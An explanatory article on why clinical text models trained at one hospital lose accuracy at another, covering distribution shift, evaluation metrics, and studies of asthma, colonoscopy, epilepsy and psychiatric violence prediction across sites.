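# Why clinical text models trained on one hospital's records often fail on another's

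## What does a clinical text model learn, and what can change between hospitals?

Much of a medical record is free text, such as progress notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. Clinical natural language processing (NLP) uses computer programs to turn this text into data, such as whether a patient has had a blood clot, how severe a disease is, or who is likely to be back in hospital within a month. Researchers use these programs to assemble groups of patients for studies. Health systems use them, less often, to measure the quality of care or identify people at risk.

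A clinical text model usually works best at the site where it was developed. At another site (a different hospital, health system or, for death records, state), its accuracy often falls. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that developers should expect this. A model learns about a site only through its data, so it can pick up anything peculiar to how that site's staff examine patients, write notes and assign codes. Following a single note from the clinic to the model's output shows where these peculiarities enter.

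### From a note to a prediction

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department types this (patient and note are invented):

> 71F, SOB x 2 days. Hx PE 2019. PE: lungs clear, L calf swollen. Mother had PE after surgery. CT chest to r/o PE.

Written out in full, the note is about a 71-year-old woman who has been short of breath for two days. In 2019 she had a pulmonary embolism, a clot in a lung artery. On examination, her lungs sound clear and her left calf is swollen. Her mother once had an embolism after an operation. The doctor has ordered a scan to rule out a new embolism.

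The letters "PE" occur four times. Once they mean physical examination, and the other three times they refer to an old embolism, another person's embolism and a possible embolism. Patterson, South and colleagues (2026), in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Semantic ambiguity is the number of things a term can stand for ("PE" can also mean pulmonary edema or peripheral edema). Contextual ambiguity concerns whether the writer affirms, denies or suspects the finding, when it applied, and to whom.

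Some information is lost before any computer is involved. The clot, if there is one, is not in the record. Lasko and colleagues point out that staff mostly cannot observe a disease process directly. They record test results, images, billing codes and narrative, and local practice influences which of these they collect and when. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about timing, arguing that each entry reflects somebody's decision that the information was worth having. A doctor at another hospital might have ordered a blood test first, or never asked about the mother.

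The note then goes into the hospital's record system with a patient identifier, a time and a note type. Researchers usually work on a copy of the records, not the live system. Patterson and colleagues warn that the people managing the copy may have mapped terms to standard vocabularies, removed identifying details or rearranged the text. If they remove dates, "Hx PE 2019" loses its year, and a model may have less information to distinguish an old clot from a recent one.

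Next, a person attaches the answer the model should learn, a step called annotation. Annotators follow a written guideline that defines the target and gives examples of what to include and leave out. For the invented note, if the question is whether the patient has ever had an embolism, the label is yes. If the question is whether she has one now, the note doesn't contain the answer, and the guideline has to specify what annotators do with "r/o". Careful annotators using different guidelines will therefore label the same words differently. Annotators also disagree when they use the same guideline, and Patterson and colleagues treat the level of agreement among human readers as a ceiling on what a program can achieve. They also caution against giving annotators information the program won't have, because an annotator who looks up the scan result produces a label that nobody could have reached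 from the note alone.

Some projects do not annotate from scratch. For example, in the National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS), the US database of violent deaths, the workers who summarise each case also code it, and their codes can serve as labels.

Training comes next. A learning algorithm takes many pairs of text and label and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The result is an estimate of how probable each label is for a given text, for text as this hospital's staff write it and labels as this project's annotators assign them. Medical knowledge gets in only so far as it helps to reproduce the labels. Lasko and colleagues stress that the algorithm has no means of separating patterns that come from disease from patterns that come from routine, and exploits both. If doctors at this hospital order a chest CT only when they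 are nearly sure of a clot, the words "CT chest" become strong evidence of a clot. At a hospital where everyone with breathlessness gets a scan, the same words are worth much less. (Pooled records from several hospitals bring a further hazard, confounding by provenance, in which signs of a record's origin become a shortcut to the label.)

The trained model then takes a new note and returns a score between 0 and 1, which a threshold chosen in advance turns into a yes or a no.

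### Three tasks and three families of system

The term "clinical text model" covers tasks that have little in common. One is extraction, which means finding a fact the writer stated and returning it in a fixed form, such as "pulmonary embolism, past, 2019". Developers usually score each mention separately.

Classification assigns a whole document or a whole patient to a category. Researchers call it phenotyping when the aim is to select patients who meet particular criteria. *The IMPACT framework and implementation for accessible in silico clinical phenotyping* uses the example of deciding whether somebody has a history of working night shifts. A patient may have thousands of notes, which may conflict, so a classifier needs a way to combine them. The score also depends on whether a program is judged on each mention or on each patient. If a patient's notes mention an embolism five times and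 the program finds only the fifth mention, it does poorly at extraction but still classifies the patient correctly.

Prediction concerns something that has not happened yet, such as a readmission or a death. The label comes from later events, so no annotator has to find it in the note. This removes one source of disagreement but introduces others. Whether a patient returns within a month depends partly on how the hospital treats and discharges people, which the note may not mention. The developer also has to cut the record off at the right moment. Lasko and colleagues describe how a record that runs too late can reveal the outcome, as when a model meant to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) learns from notes written after staff have started antibiotics.

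Systems for these tasks fall into three broad families, which *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes in historical order. Rule-based systems came first. *The word and the way* names MedLEE, cTAKES and MetaMap among the mature systems for English clinical text. Rule-based systems match the text against dictionaries and hand-written patterns. For the invented note, a rule might accept "PE" unless a colon follows it, then reject the match if "mother" or "r/o" is nearby. When a rule fails, anyone can read it and see why. But whoever wrote it had in mind particular phrases from particular records.

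The second family consists of fine-tuned models. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its developers trained it on a large body of unlabelled text, largely by hiding words and having the model fill them in. A project team then fine-tunes it by training it further on labelled notes for one task. Such a model can use the whole sentence around "PE" without anyone writing a rule. But it needs annotated examples, and each task usually needs its own model.

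Large language models (LLMs), the family behind ChatGPT, generate text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. A user can describe the task in plain words, add a few examples or none, and ask for the answer in a fixed format. Patterson and colleagues observe that the prompt then serves as the annotation guideline, so it has to define the target and cover the doubtful cases. LLMs can produce fluent statements with no basis in the note ("hallucinations"), and their answers can change when the user rewords the prompt. Many working systems combine more than one family of models.

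### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the text of a record and y for its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of drawing, from one site's records, a record with that text and that label. Distribution shift is any difference between the P(x, y) behind the training data and the P(x, y) where the model is in use. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

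The vertical bar means "given", so P(y | x) is the probability of a label once the text is known.

Testing a model at its home hospital cannot detect a shift between hospitals. Tamang, Humbert-Droz and colleagues (2023) note in *Practical Considerations for Developing Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems* that when developers randomly split their records into training and test sets, both sets describe the same population. The two sets therefore share the same P(x, y).

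In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, doctors at the second hospital might write "VTE, lung" where those at the first write "PE", while annotators at either hospital would give both phrases the same label. The correct answer for any given text has not changed, so the shift is harmless in principle, but a model has learned the correct answers only for the kinds of text in its training data. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, make the general point that nothing guarantees performance on types of variation missing from the training set. They were writing about scans, but the same reasoning applies to text.

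In prevalence shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a cancer centre sees far more pulmonary embolism than a general hospital, but doctors at both describe it in the same words.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes because the same text gets a different label. For example, one hospital's annotators may count "Hx PE 2019" as a positive case while another's count only a current clot. Changes to official definitions can have the same effect. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, cite the revised criteria for sepsis, which moved from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs and so changed which patients carry the label. Predicting the first hospital's labels more accurately does not help, because those labels are the wrong target at the second. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022)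 notes that when examples have contradictory labels in training and test data, it is even unclear what a good result would be. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy short of recalibrating the labels or annotating again.

In its standard technical sense, "label shift" means prevalence shift, in which P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not, although the name suggests a change in labelling rules. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use it this way in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, as do Butler and colleagues. However, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the term for a change in P(y | x), including disagreement among annotators, and *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) also uses it for a changed P(y | x). Readers therefore have to check the definition. Castro and colleagues use "prevalence shift" and "annotation shift", which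 are much harder to confuse.

When prevalence changes, P(y | x) generally changes too, even if the labelling rules stay the same. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month and much stronger evidence during an epidemic. Likewise, notes containing "CT chest to r/o PE" will more often be followed by a confirmed clot where clots are common. So annotators at two hospitals may still be following the same rules even if similar notes carry different labels. Checking this requires comparing the rules or having both teams label the same notes.

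Butler and colleagues consider combinations of these shifts more common in healthcare than shifts that occur alone. A new hospital can easily differ in phrasing, patients and coding habits at once.

### Measuring performance, and an example with invented numbers

Four measures recur in this field. Sensitivity, which NLP researchers call recall, is the share of true cases that the model finds. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of its positive findings that are true. F1 is their harmonic mean:

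F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 combines precision and sensitivity into a single score from 0 to 1. The score lies closer to the lower of the two, so high sensitivity cannot make up for very low precision. F1 is common in NLP papers, but Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, advise against using it for medical prediction models. It does not count the patients the model correctly left unflagged, and its value changes if the positive and negative outcomes are swapped.

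The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It needs no threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although hardly any patient would then cross a sensible threshold. A model can therefore keep its AUC at a new hospital while its yes-or-no answers become much less reliable.

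Suppose two hospitals each run the same model on 10,000 patients. The model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly labels as negative.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| True cases found | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 900 / 1,350 ≈ 0.67 | 90 / 585 ≈ 0.15 |
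| F1 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Share of all answers correct | 94.5% | 94.95% |

Two out of three flagged patients at Hospital A have the condition, compared with fewer than one in six at Hospital B. The model is the same, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but Hospital B has far fewer cases to find and more healthy people who can be flagged by mistake. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which raises them from 1:9 to 2:1 at Hospital A but only from 1:99 to 2:11 at Hospital B. The share of correct answers is slightly higher at Hospital B, where a program that flagged nobody would be correct for 99% of patients. The AUC would be the same at both hospitals if the scores within each group were distributed the same way, because it always compares one case with one non-case, however many there are of each.

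*Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to a prostate cancer blood test. Given the assumed rates of disease at each age, a positive result implies a 97% probability of cancer in an 80-year-old man but under 5% in a 25-year-old. The paper adds that sensitivity and specificity are constant only in theory, because the choice of patients and of reference standard affects both. A real move between hospitals would probably change them too. Low precision at a new site may mean that the condition is rarer there, that the model handles the local phrasing badly, or that the local annotators apply a stricter rule. Reporting sensitivity, specificity and the share of true cases alongside precision helps separate the first explanation from the other two.

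## How do wording and record formats differ from one hospital to the next?

Two doctors who agree entirely about a patient can still write notes with few words in common. Their hospitals may also file those notes under different names, lay them out differently and lose different parts of them. Most of these differences are covariate shift, a change in a model's inputs rather than in how those inputs relate to the correct output. A program developed at one hospital is based only on that hospital's phrasing and layout.

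The main studies, from 2017 to 2023, tested rule-based systems or fine-tuned BERT-type models. A current model would probably score differently on the same notes, so the studies' accuracy figures have dated more than their findings about the records. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (2026) still treats differences in document structure and vocabulary as a cause of lost accuracy.

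### Words and abbreviations

Clinical notes use many names for *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Carrell (2017), in *Adapting clinical NLP methods for multi-site medical products research*, reports that one term covers 63% of mentions, six more cover another 32%, and 23 others cover the last 5%. A developer working from a few hundred notes will probably see the first seven terms and write rules for those. Missing the other 23 hardly matters at the developer's own hospital, but the same rules could miss most of the cases at a hospital where staff habitually use one of them.

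Abbreviations cause the opposite problem, because one abbreviation can have several meanings, as "PE" did in the invented note. They are also common. In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 rewrote 1,618 physicians' notes in a standard form and expanded an average of 15.8 abbreviations per note. Carrell's team was looking for side effects of psychiatric drugs, which clinicians often shorten to "SE", and checked 50 of the 18,542 notes that contained those letters. In 33 of the 50, "SE" was part of a street address and meant the south-east quadrant of a city. In another, it was a Spanish pronoun. A hospital in a city without quadrants would have almost no such addresses, so a program could safely treat "SE" as "side effect" there, but it would raise false alarms on most of the notes Carrell's team checked.

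Developers may loosen a program's matching to catch misspellings, but this can also create false matches. A program that tolerates one missing letter will catch "abominal pain", but Carrell points out that it will also confuse "addiction to opioids" with "addition of opioids".

Sometimes hospitals keep records in different languages. *Natural Language Processing for Assessing Quality Indicators* covers Korean colonoscopy reports, some written in English and others in Korean or a mixture of the two. The developers could not use existing systems, which relied on English dictionaries, so they compiled a lexicon of Korean and English terms. Smaller differences exist within one language, such as the site-specific words in Dutch psychiatric notes.

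### Headings, templates and copied text

Many notes follow an order called SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the examiner finds), assessment and plan. Programs use the headings to interpret the text below them. For example, "asthma" under "Family history" usually means that a relative has asthma.

The headings are less regular than the scheme suggests. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) lists 73 different header strings for one collection of notes. Nineteen name body systems, and several of those, such as "cardiovascular", can appear under either the patient's reported symptoms or the physical examination. The program assigns these headings to the nearest parent heading above them. If clinicians at another hospital leave out the parent heading, this rule fails or picks the wrong parent. Language models that divide notes into sections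 also make mistakes. In *MedSlice* (2025), fine-tuned models still put too much or too little text into sections with ambiguous or inconsistent boundaries, and those notes came only from academic medical centres.

Software that drafts notes has added another source of variation. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) compared two language models that write notes from transcripts of medical encounters. The instructions specified headings such as "Subjective". The larger model used them in all 248 of its notes, while the smaller one wrote "S:", "O:", "A:" and "P:" in all 250, like the notes it was trained on. The larger model also marked an average of 3.44 items per note as not documented, while the smaller marked none. Two hospitals with similar patients and doctors could therefore have different-looking notes because they bought different products.

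Templates cause more problems than headings because they change the grammar. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* (Fu, Vassilaki and colleagues, 2022) compared how staff at an academic medical centre, a network of community health systems and a community hospital record whether older people can dress, bathe and feed themselves.

At the academic centre, the older record system inserted a sentence saying that the patient could do the following tasks alone, followed by a list. This sentence appeared 12,582 times. After the centre moved to software from the company Epic in 2018, some notes instead contained a questionnaire, with lines like "Do you have difficulty dressing or bathing? No". In the community network, therapists filled in templates with entries such as "Bed Mobility Goal: Moderate assistance". Staff at the community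 hospital used almost no templates and described patients in their own words.

Standard software had little trouble with the long sentence but struggled with the questionnaire, because the usual tools for detecting negation work on one sentence at a time. "Difficulty dressing or bathing" is in one sentence and "No" is in the next, so the tools miss that the patient has no difficulty. The therapists' template gives a target for the patient, which a program can easily misread as the patient's present condition. The academic centre also shows that replacing a hospital's record system can cause this kind of shift, even when the model stays at the same hospital.

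Checklists can be misread when their layout is lost. Carrell gives an example in which dozens of symptoms run together in one paragraph, with a pair of brackets between each symptom and the next. The only "x" is in the brackets between vomiting and abdominal pain. A person can tell from the start of the list that the mark belongs to the symptom after it, abdominal pain, but a program that attaches marks to the preceding symptom will record vomiting.

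That checklist contains the misspelling "abominal", which Carrell found in 591 other notes, too many for clinicians to have typed it by hand each time. He cites a study in which clinicians typed less than 20% of a note's text, and the rest was copied or inserted. Much of the inserted text isn't about any particular patient. In his side-effects project, hypothetical mentions (such as a statement that dry mouth is a common side effect of many drugs) were three to five times as common as actual side effects. A hospital that pastes more warnings into its notes will get more false alarms from the same keyword search.

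### Note types and missing text

Selecting the right documents can be difficult because the labels for note types can vary even within one hospital. *DENSE* (2025) describes an audit of 2.4 million notes in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. The labels included "progress note", "Progress Note" and "Progress note MICU". A filter that looks for an exact match with one of these misses the others without warning. The database also has separate "Nursing" and "Nursing/other" categories, and a developer at another hospital could not guess from the names that only the first holds the structured nursing progress notes.

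Copying notes from the live record system into a research database can change their meaning. In one of Carrell's examples, a doctor wrote that a patient with lung disease was "oxygen and steroid dependent", and began the next line with "on oxycontin and oxycodone", two opioid painkillers. The database did not keep the line break, so the text seemed to describe someone dependent on oxycontin, and a program searching for opioid addiction counted the patient as a case.

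The database may also hold versions of a note that doctors don't see, because record systems keep every saved version, as the law requires, but show only the latest. In the side-effects project, about 1.74 million notes were stored as 1.93 million copies, and one note had 53 versions. A program that counts how often a diagnosis appears would count it again in each version unless someone removed the duplicates first.

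Some text never reaches the program. Carrell mentions PDF files that hold only scanned images of a page. He also describes a study of opioid abuse and overdose in which the four participating organisations could supply very different material. One had notes from outpatient clinics, hospitals, emergency departments and its own addiction treatment service. Another had outpatient information for only some patients, as terms that other software had already extracted, plus insurance claims. If an overdose is described only in an emergency note and the site cannot supply emergency notes, the program cannot distinguish that patient from one who never overdosed.

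### Asthma at two hospitals

Sohn, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical documentation variations and NLP system portability*, measured how much two hospitals' notes on asthma differed overall. They used the records of 298 children from a birth cohort (a group followed from birth) at each of two hospitals, the Mayo Clinic and Sanford Children's Hospital, which had different record systems.

For the comparison of words, they split the text into words, reduced these to their stems (so that "wheezes" and "wheezing" count together) and represented each hospital's notes as a list of numbers, one per stem. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

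similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two hospitals' values for each stem and adds up the products. The denominator removes the effect of one hospital having more text. The result is 1 if both hospitals use all stems in the same proportions and 0 if they have no stems in common.

The two hospitals' notes were much closer in subject matter than in wording, with a similarity of 0.669 for words, 0.944 for topics and 0.971 for asthma-related concepts. A concept groups different expressions for the same thing, so "SOB" at one hospital and "dyspnea" at the other would lower the word similarity but not the concept similarity. The hospitals also differed in which major types of note contained the asthma information.

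Sohn and colleagues took a rule-based system that applies a fixed set of criteria for asthma and moved it from Mayo to Sanford. Its F1 was 0.937 at Mayo, but the first prototype at Sanford reached only 0.813. Refining the system for Sanford's notes raised F1 to 0.908, which recovered about three quarters of the 0.124 drop.

A refined system can score misleadingly well if its developers test it on the records they used to refine it. A companion study, *Natural Language Processing for Asthma Ascertainment in Different Practice Settings* (2018), avoided this by setting aside 297 Sanford children for a blind test. The adapted system identified 74 of them as having asthma and a human reviewer identified 72, with 66 in common. That gives a sensitivity of 92%, a precision of 89% and an F1 of about 0.90, so the improvement was not limited to the records used for refinement.

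Sohn and colleagues argue that the similarity of two hospitals' concepts is a guide to whether a system built at one will work well at the other. The asthma result fits this view: the criteria depend on concepts that both hospitals record, so most of the repair consisted of teaching the system new ways of writing them. But the study covered only one disease at two hospitals, with no pair of hospitals with dissimilar concepts for comparison, so it cannot establish the rule. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) describes a loosely similar result for a much newer kind of system, which writes reports from EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). A model from one site, tested at another, produced reports that kept much of the right content but did not follow the second site's reporting conventions.

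### Colonoscopy reports from four settings

Colonoscopy reports might be easier to process across hospitals than asthma notes, which are loose narrative, because each report describes one standard procedure, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Carrell, Schoen and colleagues (2017) adapted an existing system that measures the quality of these examinations, using colonoscopy and pathology reports from 2013 to 2015. The reports came from four settings that differed in location, type of practice, how doctors were paid and record system.

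The adaptation succeeded, but it took much more time and effort than the team had planned for, more than two years by Carrell's own account. Collecting the right reports, handling their structure and interpreting local language were all far harder with four settings than with one. One lead site did all the software engineering, so the sites' programming skills don't explain the difficulty. The choice of vendor doesn't fully explain it either, because three of the four sites used Epic and Carrell still describes four different environments.

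The program needed both the colonoscopy report and the pathology report to determine whether a polyp was precancerous, but nothing in the data linked the two. A doctor can easily match them in a patient's chart, but the researchers had to search pathology reports for words such as "cecum" and "sigmoid" and then match them to colonoscopies by date. Carrell reports that 1,630 of 1,786 pathology reports had the same date as the procedure, so matching only on the same day would have missed the other 156, or about 9%.

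High accuracy on varied reports is still possible. *Accurate identification of colonoscopy quality and polyp findings using natural language processing* (2017) reports 99.6% sensitivity and 100% precision in identifying whether the examination reached the cecum, the far end of the large bowel, across diverse types of report. For polyps of 10 mm or more, sensitivity was 90.5%, with a wide confidence interval of 69.6% to 98.8%. Identifying whether the camera reached the cecum is a narrow task, and most reports word this finding in a few predictable ways. Carrell also concludes from his projects that simpler tasks are the best candidates for use at several sites.

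Even a simple task can need several attempts. Carrell describes a program that extracted the degree of narrowing in arteries from imaging reports at seven hospitals. Its developers had designed it to be portable, but they still had to produce a second version that checked the type of examination and a third that ignored standard text about normal ranges. A phrase such as "50–69% stenosis" (narrowing) is a finding in one report and part of a printed reference scale in another.

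### Finding the documents in the eMERGE network

Those seven hospitals belonged to eMERGE, a US research network that combines genetic data with medical records. Its members have long exchanged programs for identifying patients with particular diseases, and in 2019–2020 they ran a pilot to add language processing to six of these programs. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* (Pacheco, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) describes the pilot. For each disease, a lead site developed the program and at least one other site checked its results against patients' charts.

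Sites reported trouble identifying the right documents more often than trouble handling their format. A program might require "radiology notes", but the receiving hospitals had no ready-made category of that name, so staff had to go through their local document types and decide which ones belonged. They had the same problem with medical departments and with sections inside notes, and often had to resolve it by hand.

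One site that validated a program for finding patients with atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema, had many of its dermatology records on paper. Nobody had converted them into text the program could process, so it missed many patients. Better language processing could not have helped, because the evidence was not in the electronic record.

Sites that did have the documents still ran into some familiar problems. General educational material for patients in the notes lowered accuracy at some sites, which the researchers had not expected. Some sites used a colon to end a statement, while others used it to introduce a list. Conventions like these would break the colon rule for "PE" in the invented note. Negation was the most common language problem. For example, one program counted a patient as a case even though the note described the atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) as "no longer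 present".

The network's accuracy figures mostly compare programs with and without language processing, so they don't isolate how much accuracy is lost when a program moves to another hospital. For atopic dermatitis, adding language processing raised sensitivity from 51–54% to 63–75%, depending on the site and patient group. For patients with both asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, it raised overall sensitivity from 38% to 54%, but the program did worse at the validating site. Pacheco and colleagues suspect this was because the program used feature counts. That is plausible, because how often a term occurs depends on how many notes a hospital keeps and how much its staff copy, as well as on the patient's illness.

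The account of obstacles comes from an informal survey and meetings, and was partly recalled near the end of the project. It is good evidence that these obstacles exist, but weaker evidence of how much each one matters.

### Epilepsy notes: finding the passage and interpreting it

Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, come closer to separating the two kinds of failure. They fine-tuned BERT-type models at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists. The models classified each patient as seizure-free, having seizures or impossible to classify, and extracted any text that gave the frequency of seizures or the date of the last one.

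The system first used a simple program to find the section headed "History of Present Illness" or "Interval History" and keep up to 1,506 characters, because the models could take only a limited amount of text. The models then processed only that passage, so they could not recover an answer that lay outside it.

The team tested the system, without further training, on 100 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan. Some of these notes had no such headings, so the researchers changed the first step to look for phrases such as "the patient was last seen" and, if it found none, to take the beginning of the note. When they checked the passages by hand, 85% contained all the correct information. In the other 15%, the first step had left out information the models needed.

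Across all the Michigan notes, including those with an incomplete passage, agreement with human reviewers on seizure freedom was 0.12 lower than on specialists' notes at Penn. Xie and colleagues don't report results separately for the notes with a complete passage, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from missing text and how much from misreading the text that was there. Agreement on the extraction tasks fell by only 0.01, from 0.90 at Penn to 0.89 for seizure frequency and from 0.88 to 0.87 for the date of the last seizure.

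These extraction scores look better than they would if every note contained an answer. Only 33% of the Michigan notes stated a seizure frequency, so a program that always returned nothing would have been right about the other 67%. The comparison between hospitals is still reasonable because a similar share of the Penn notes stated one. The Michigan test also used only one reviewer and one run of the system, while the Penn tests used five runs.

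Xie and colleagues ran another test on Penn notes written by neurologists who did not specialise in epilepsy and by clinicians outside neurology. The hospital and note format were the same, and only the writers' specialty changed.

| | Penn, epilepsy specialists | Penn, other neurologists | Penn, non-neurologists | Michigan, epilepsy specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that state a seizure frequency | 36% | 14% | 7% | 33% |
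| Notes that date the last seizure | 50% | 48% | 36% | 51% |
| Notes that don't allow a classification | 8% | 20% | 35% | 14% |
| Change in agreement on seizure freedom | baseline | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.12 |

The other neurologists' notes were no harder for people to interpret. Two annotators agreed on whether patients were seizure-free equally well for both groups of neurologists, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.82. For non-neurologists' notes, kappa was 0.74.

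In one exception, the system's F1 for extracting seizure frequency was 0.12 higher on non-neurologists' notes than on specialists' notes. This was because hardly any of the non-neurologists' notes contained a frequency (first row of the table), and the system was good at returning nothing when there was none. On both extraction tasks, when a note did contain an answer, the overlap between the system's text and the correct text was at least 0.11 lower for non-neurologists' notes.

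The researchers compared each Penn test note with the training notes. They separated the sentence containing the answer from the text around it and measured how similar each was in spelling and meaning. The most consistent difference was in the meaning of the surrounding text. An epilepsy specialist writes mostly about epilepsy, while a cardiologist might mention a seizure and then discuss the heart. Errors in classifying seizure freedom were most strongly associated with surrounding text unlike the training notes, while extraction errors were most strongly associated with an unfamiliar answer sentence.

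This could explain why extraction still worked on the Michigan notes, since specialists there presumably write "last seizure was in 2015" much as they do at Penn. Xie and colleagues could not check this because privacy rules kept the Michigan notes out of the similarity analysis. But on seizure freedom, performance fell more between specialties within one hospital than between hospitals within one specialty, although the adjusted first step may have improved the Michigan results somewhat. A hospital that tests such a system only on its epilepsy clinic's notes will learn little about how it performs on notes from other specialties.

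## How much accuracy is lost when a trained model moves?

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves in two ways. They can compare its score at the original hospital with its score at the new one, or they can compare its score at the new hospital with that of a model trained there. The results can differ a lot, because some hospitals' records are harder than others for any model. If a model falls from 0.80 to 0.70, but a locally trained one would also have scored 0.70, it has lost nothing by moving. The second comparison takes more work, since somebody has to label enough records at the new hospital to train a model on them.

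### Violence on psychiatric wards in Utrecht and Rotterdam

In *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (2019), Menger, Spruit and colleagues trained a model at each of two Dutch psychiatric institutions, then tested each model at the other. One was the psychiatry department of the academic medical centre in Utrecht, with 3,189 admissions from 2013 to 2018. The other was a general psychiatric hospital in the Rotterdam area that also treats addiction, with 3,253 admissions from 2016 to 2018. To make the groups more alike, they left out Rotterdam's forensic, long-term and addiction-only wards, which reduced its 47 wards to 11.

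The models used notes that psychiatrists and nurses had written from four weeks before admission to the end of the first 24 hours. The outcome came from incident forms, which staff at both sites had to fill in after any violence towards another person. An admission counted as violent if staff reported at least one incident after the first day and within four weeks. Verbal threats counted, but self-harm and vandalism did not. In Utrecht, 290 admissions (9.1%) were violent, compared with 247 (7.6%) in Rotterdam.

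Paragraph2vec first turned each admission's notes into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar words in similar contexts got similar lists. It learned to do this from a large collection of notes, without any information about violence. A support vector machine then fitted a boundary between the lists from violent admissions and the rest. For the local scores, the researchers repeatedly trained on four fifths of a site's admissions and tested on the remaining fifth, keeping all of a patient's admissions on the same side of the split.

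| | Utrecht, local model | Utrecht, Rotterdam's model | Rotterdam, local model | Rotterdam, Utrecht's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.764 | 0.643 |
| Violent admissions found | 97 of 290 | 72 of 290 | 83 of 247 | 33 of 247 |
| False alarms | 188 | 217 | 159 | 213 |
| Precision | 34% | 25% | 34% | 13% |

The training method transferred well, since a model trained from scratch in Rotterdam had an AUC that did not differ significantly from Utrecht's. But each trained model did worse at the other hospital than the model trained there, and both differences were statistically significant. In Rotterdam, the imported model flagged 246 admissions, about as many as the local model's 242, but was right about only 33 of them. Picking 246 admissions at random would have been right about roughly 19.

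Utrecht's model transferred worse than Rotterdam's. In Rotterdam, it scored 0.121 below the local model and 0.154 below its own score in Utrecht. Rotterdam's model, when used in Utrecht, scored 0.075 below the local model and 0.042 below its own score in Rotterdam.

In all four tests, the number of flagged admissions was close to the number of violent ones because Menger and colleagues chose thresholds that balanced false alarms against missed cases. A hospital can do this only if it already knows roughly how many violent admissions to expect. The counts therefore reflect how well each model ranked the patients, but not any additional errors caused by a threshold that no longer fits.

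Even the local models missed two thirds of violent admissions, so matching them is a modest standard. Menger and colleagues cite a review in which the four most widely used violence checklists had a median AUC of 0.72. The comparison is rough because the data sets differ, but Rotterdam's model did about as well in Utrecht as an ordinary checklist, and Utrecht's model did worse than that in Rotterdam. Checklists also have trouble transferring between populations, since earlier meta-analyses had found that only a small subset of risk factors for violence hold across them.

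### Was it the wording?

Menger and colleagues also looked for the words most closely associated with violence at each site. "Aggressive", "aggression", "walks" and "walked" were on both lists. Other words had only rough counterparts, such as "colleague" in Utrecht and "staff" in Rotterdam, or "door" in Utrecht and "office" in Rotterdam. A model that had learned to rely on "colleague" would probably get less information from notes that say "staff".

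But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the word lists came from a separate analysis and the models did not use them. That analysis only checked whether each of the 1,000 most common terms was present, and each term was only weakly correlated with violence. Some of the differences may also have little to do with vocabulary. "Emergency medication" was on Utrecht's list and "seclusion room" on Rotterdam's, perhaps because the wards responded differently to agitated patients.

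Another example is "dejected", which was associated with less violence in Utrecht. About 24% of Utrecht's admissions had a diagnosis of mood, depressive or bipolar disorder, compared with 10% of Rotterdam's, so a word that picks out low-spirited and mostly peaceful patients was less useful for prediction in Rotterdam. Hospitals can have different predictive words because their patients differ, and these two groups differed considerably.

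| | Utrecht | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 34.0 | 45.9 |
| Men | 48.2% | 64.5% |
| Substance-related disorder | 3.1% | 11.5% |
| No diagnosis recorded within 12 weeks | 24.9% | 42.8% |
| Share of all incidents that fell in the first four weeks | 68.4% | 48.8% |

The model trained on Rotterdam's records did nearly as well there as Utrecht's model did in Utrecht, so Rotterdam's patients were not much harder to predict. Utrecht's model did worse in Rotterdam because what it had learned did not fully match what predicted outcomes there. The notes may have been worded differently, the patients may have differed, or both.

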